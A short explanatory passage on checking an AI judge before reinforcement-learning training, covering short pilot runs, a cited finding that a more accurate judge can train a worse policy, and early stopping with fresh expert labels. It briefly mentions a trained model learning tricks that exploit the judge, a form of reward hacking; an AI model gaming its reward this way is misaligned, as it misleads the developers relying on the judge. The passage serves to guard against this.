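The short training run matters even if the judge passes the other steps, because the new model can learn tricks in training that it wouldn't produce on request. Raychev and colleagues also found that a judge with higher accuracy on a fixed test can train a worse policy. If accuracy on the held-out tasks peaks at step 200 in the short run, a cautious developer might stop the real run at step 100 and have experts label a new sample before continuing. That margin is a guess, since nobody has established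 how well the peak on tasks with known answers predicts the peak on open-ended ones.
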